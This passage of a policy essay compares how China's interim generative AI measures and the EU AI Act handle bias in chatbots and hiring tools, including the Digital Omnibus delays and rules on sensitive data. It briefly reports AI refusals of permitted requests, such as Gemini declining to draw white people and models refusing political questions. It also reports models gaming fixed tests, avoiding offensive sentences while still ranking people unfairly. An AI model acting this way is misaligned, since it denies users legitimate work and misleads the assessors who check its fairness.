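Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that 1,245 services had completed filing by the end of October 2026. Another 955 applications that use an already filed model had registered.

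There is much less evidence of action against discrimination. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported in September that a national campaign had removed more than 5.6 million pieces of content and acted against more than 49,000 accounts. The campaign's stated targets were false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. The penalties Xinhua describes were for impersonation and for sexual or other material harmful to minors. In April, regulators punished three platforms for failing to label AI-generated content, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026).

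The duty may have an effect even though no penalties have been reported, since companies may remove discriminatory answers before release to pass the assessment. But outsiders can't tell how much of this they do. The standard is officially a recommendation, though according to its introduction it supports the filing process. Georgetown University's CSET, which published the English translation, doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so quickly.

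Political questions have been a prominent part of the testing from the start. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that companies had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions their models would decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

*Chinese AI Models Refuse or Distort Political Questions* (2026) describes a study in which Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton compared four Chinese models with five Western ones on 145 politically sensitive questions. Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews, in *China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds*, that the Chinese models were more likely to refuse or to answer inaccurately. The comparison can't separate the effect of the law from that of the training text, which also differs between countries. Western models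 also have this problem. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board found models from four American companies more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise a government if its country restricts political speech.

Still, a Chinese company can't comply with only the ban on discrimination, because the same assessment covers both lists. The lists can also conflict. The assessment penalises ethnic slurs, but a chatbot that described the Chinese state's treatment of Uyghurs as discrimination might also fail it, for harming the national image or undermining unity.

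### The EU duty to examine data

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its main duty to correct bias on developers of "high-risk" systems, which include tools for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows how the duty now reads. Under Article 10, developers must examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The duty covers only biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

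This is much narrower than bias in general. If a hiring tool's training data mentions more female nurses than male, the developer doesn't have to even out the numbers unless the imbalance is likely to cause one of those harms.

Examining data isn't enough, because some biases appear only when a system is used. Karvonen and Marks produced one by adding a company's careers page to the prompt, without changing the training data. Article 9 partly addresses this. It requires developers to identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, reduce them as far as is technically feasible and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The remaining risk must be acceptable, so the law doesn't require the complete removal of bias, which Resnik considers impossible.

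### What developers of general-purpose models owe

A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it can produce stereotypes. Since August 2025, the developer of the model behind it has had to keep technical documentation that describes any methods used to detect identifiable biases in the data. The developer must also inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. None of these duties requires a developer to correct a stereotype, and developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of them.

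Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which can include large-scale harm to fundamental rights. Ordinary stereotypes probably do not qualify, even if they lead a chatbot with a billion users to give women worse advice about pay. The Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and researchers have found similar biases in GPT-2 and even in word vectors.

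The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers who sign it agree to document how they looked for bias. They must always assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, but the code sets no limit on biased output.

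### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national supervisors weren't ready. Hiring tools and other listed uses now have until 2 December 2027. AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, has until 2 August 2028.

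A private employer's existing tool may be exempt for longer, because the duties apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Developers update language models often, but the regulation doesn't specify whether switching to a newer model is a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

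EU equality law still prohibits employers from discriminating during the delay, including through neutral practices that put a group at an unjustified disadvantage. The Omnibus postponed the duty to look for bias before anyone complains, the same duty that Colorado abandoned.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

EU data protection law forbids companies to process data about a person's ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, with limited exceptions. This makes some biases hard to find. Suppose a hiring tool favours graduates of certain schools that few ethnic minority applicants attended. A test that changes only the applicant's name would miss this bias because the school stays the same. If the employer knew its applicants' ethnicity, it might see that 40 per cent of majority applicants passed but only 25 per cent of minority applicants did, and start looking for the cause.

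The original AI Act let only developers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to employers and others who deploy high-risk systems, and to developers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The EU reasoned that deployers can introduce bias too, and that systems outside the high-risk category can also keep people from public services. The wider permission creates no duty to look for bias. It has applied since July 2026, so developers can use it to prepare for 2027.

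The processing must be strictly necessary, and a company may not use real sensitive data if invented or anonymised data would work as well, so it must try a name-swap test first. It must also restrict access to the data, record why it needed the data, not share it with anyone else, and delete it once the bias is corrected. Sex and age aren't among the specially protected categories, so a company can check pass rates for women without this permission.

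Collecting such data is risky because a file that links applicants to their religion or sexual orientation could do great damage if someone stole it or used it to reject them. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities supported the Omnibus's practical aims but warned that it must not weaken the protection of personal data, and listed this permission among their concerns, according to Mondaq, a site for legal commentary. Defenders can reply that without the data, the employer in the example would unknowingly go on rejecting minority applicants. That argument is convincing for a hiring tool, where the harm is serious and a name-swap test can miss it. It is weaker for a chatbot that writes stories, since its developer can count the invented characters without knowing anything about its users.

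The safeguards also make some checks harder. A company that deletes the data after correcting a bias can't use the same records to check whether the bias returns after an update. The ban on sharing also seems to prevent a vendor from combining applicants' records from different customers, although customers could still share totals that don't identify anyone.

China's standard has no comparable exception. Before a company trains a model on sensitive personal information, it must obtain each person's separate consent or have another legal basis. This requirement protects privacy better, but people who refuse consent may differ from those who give it, so the company may not be able to tell from the data how the model treats everyone.

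### One chatbot under both laws

Suppose a company offers the same general chatbot in Shanghai and Berlin. In Shanghai, the company must act to prevent discrimination when it chooses training data, and again after launch if it finds discriminatory answers. In Berlin, it must document the model and tell users they are talking to an AI. If the chatbot writes that old people shouldn't be allowed to work, the AI Act doesn't require the company to correct the chatbot.

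An employer in each city then pastes CVs into the chatbot and asks for a ranking. In Berlin, the Act classes this use as high-risk. It exempts some tools that only do preparatory work, but never one that profiles people, and ranking applicants by suitability almost certainly counts as profiling. From December 2027, someone must therefore check the system for bias and correct any they find before the employer relies on it.

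That somebody may be the employer, because under the Act an organisation that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose takes over the developer's duties. The employer would be responsible for training data it has never seen. The chatbot's developer would normally have to help, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, as cautious developers are likely to do. The employer could still test the rankings with its own prompts. If it can't meet the other duties, it should buy a tool whose maker can.

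In Shanghai, the interim measures don't apply to a business that uses generative AI without offering it to the public. The chatbot's developer still has duties, but the test it must pass covers discriminatory sentences rather than rankings, so a model that consistently ranked women five places lower could pass. The measures add little here to other Chinese laws, which ban discrimination in hiring and require automated decisions about people to be fair.

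| | China's interim measures | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot makes a sexist claim | Correction required | No duty to correct |
| It makes every nurse in its stories a woman | Duty unclear, and the test misses it | No duty to correct |
| An employer uses it to rank applicants | Employer's internal use exempt | Correction required from December 2027 |

### Risks of the two mandates

The best defence of China's approach is that a company knows in advance how many questions it must test and what score it needs. The standard also limits over-correction by allowing a model to refuse no more than 15 of 300 questions that it ought to answer. These questions must cover gender, age and health as well as China's political system and history. The AI Act sets no such limit. A test like China's might have caught Gemini's refusals to draw white people.

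But the limit protects speech less than it seems to, because the company chooses the questions and can choose easy ones. Evasive and false answers also don't count as refusals, and Pan and Xu found inaccurate answers as well as refusals. In the United States, the free speech objections that xAI raised against Colorado would apply much more strongly to a general ban on discriminatory text. Some Chinese officials also worry about overregulation, though their concern is falling behind in technology, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025).

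Companies can also prepare for a fixed test. Woo, a Wall Street Journal reporter, found that specialised agencies now help Chinese companies pass. Monthly updates and random samples make it harder to memorise answers, but they don't help much if the questions don't measure unfair treatment. A model can learn to avoid offensive sentences without changing how it ranks people, much as GPT-3.5 learned to praise African Americans but continued to associate their dialect with negative traits.

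The EU's duty concerns the right harm but doesn't say how much of it is acceptable. A developer of a hiring tool doesn't know whether a gap of two percentage points between equally qualified groups is allowed. Defenders reply that one number couldn't suit both a hiring tool and a medical scanner, and that courts have decades of experience in judging discrimination. That flexibility also partly answers Park's objection that the Act imposes one package of rules on very different systems, because developers can choose thresholds to suit the task. But it gives little help to a small company that wants to know whether it may launch its product, and the standards that might clarify this are late.

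Company-written tests are a problem in the EU too, because developers of hiring tools will largely assess themselves. A developer could choose a lenient threshold, pass and put the tool on sale. The Act lets equality bodies obtain the developer's documentation through the market supervisors, but whether they find lenient thresholds will depend on having staff who can repeat the tests.
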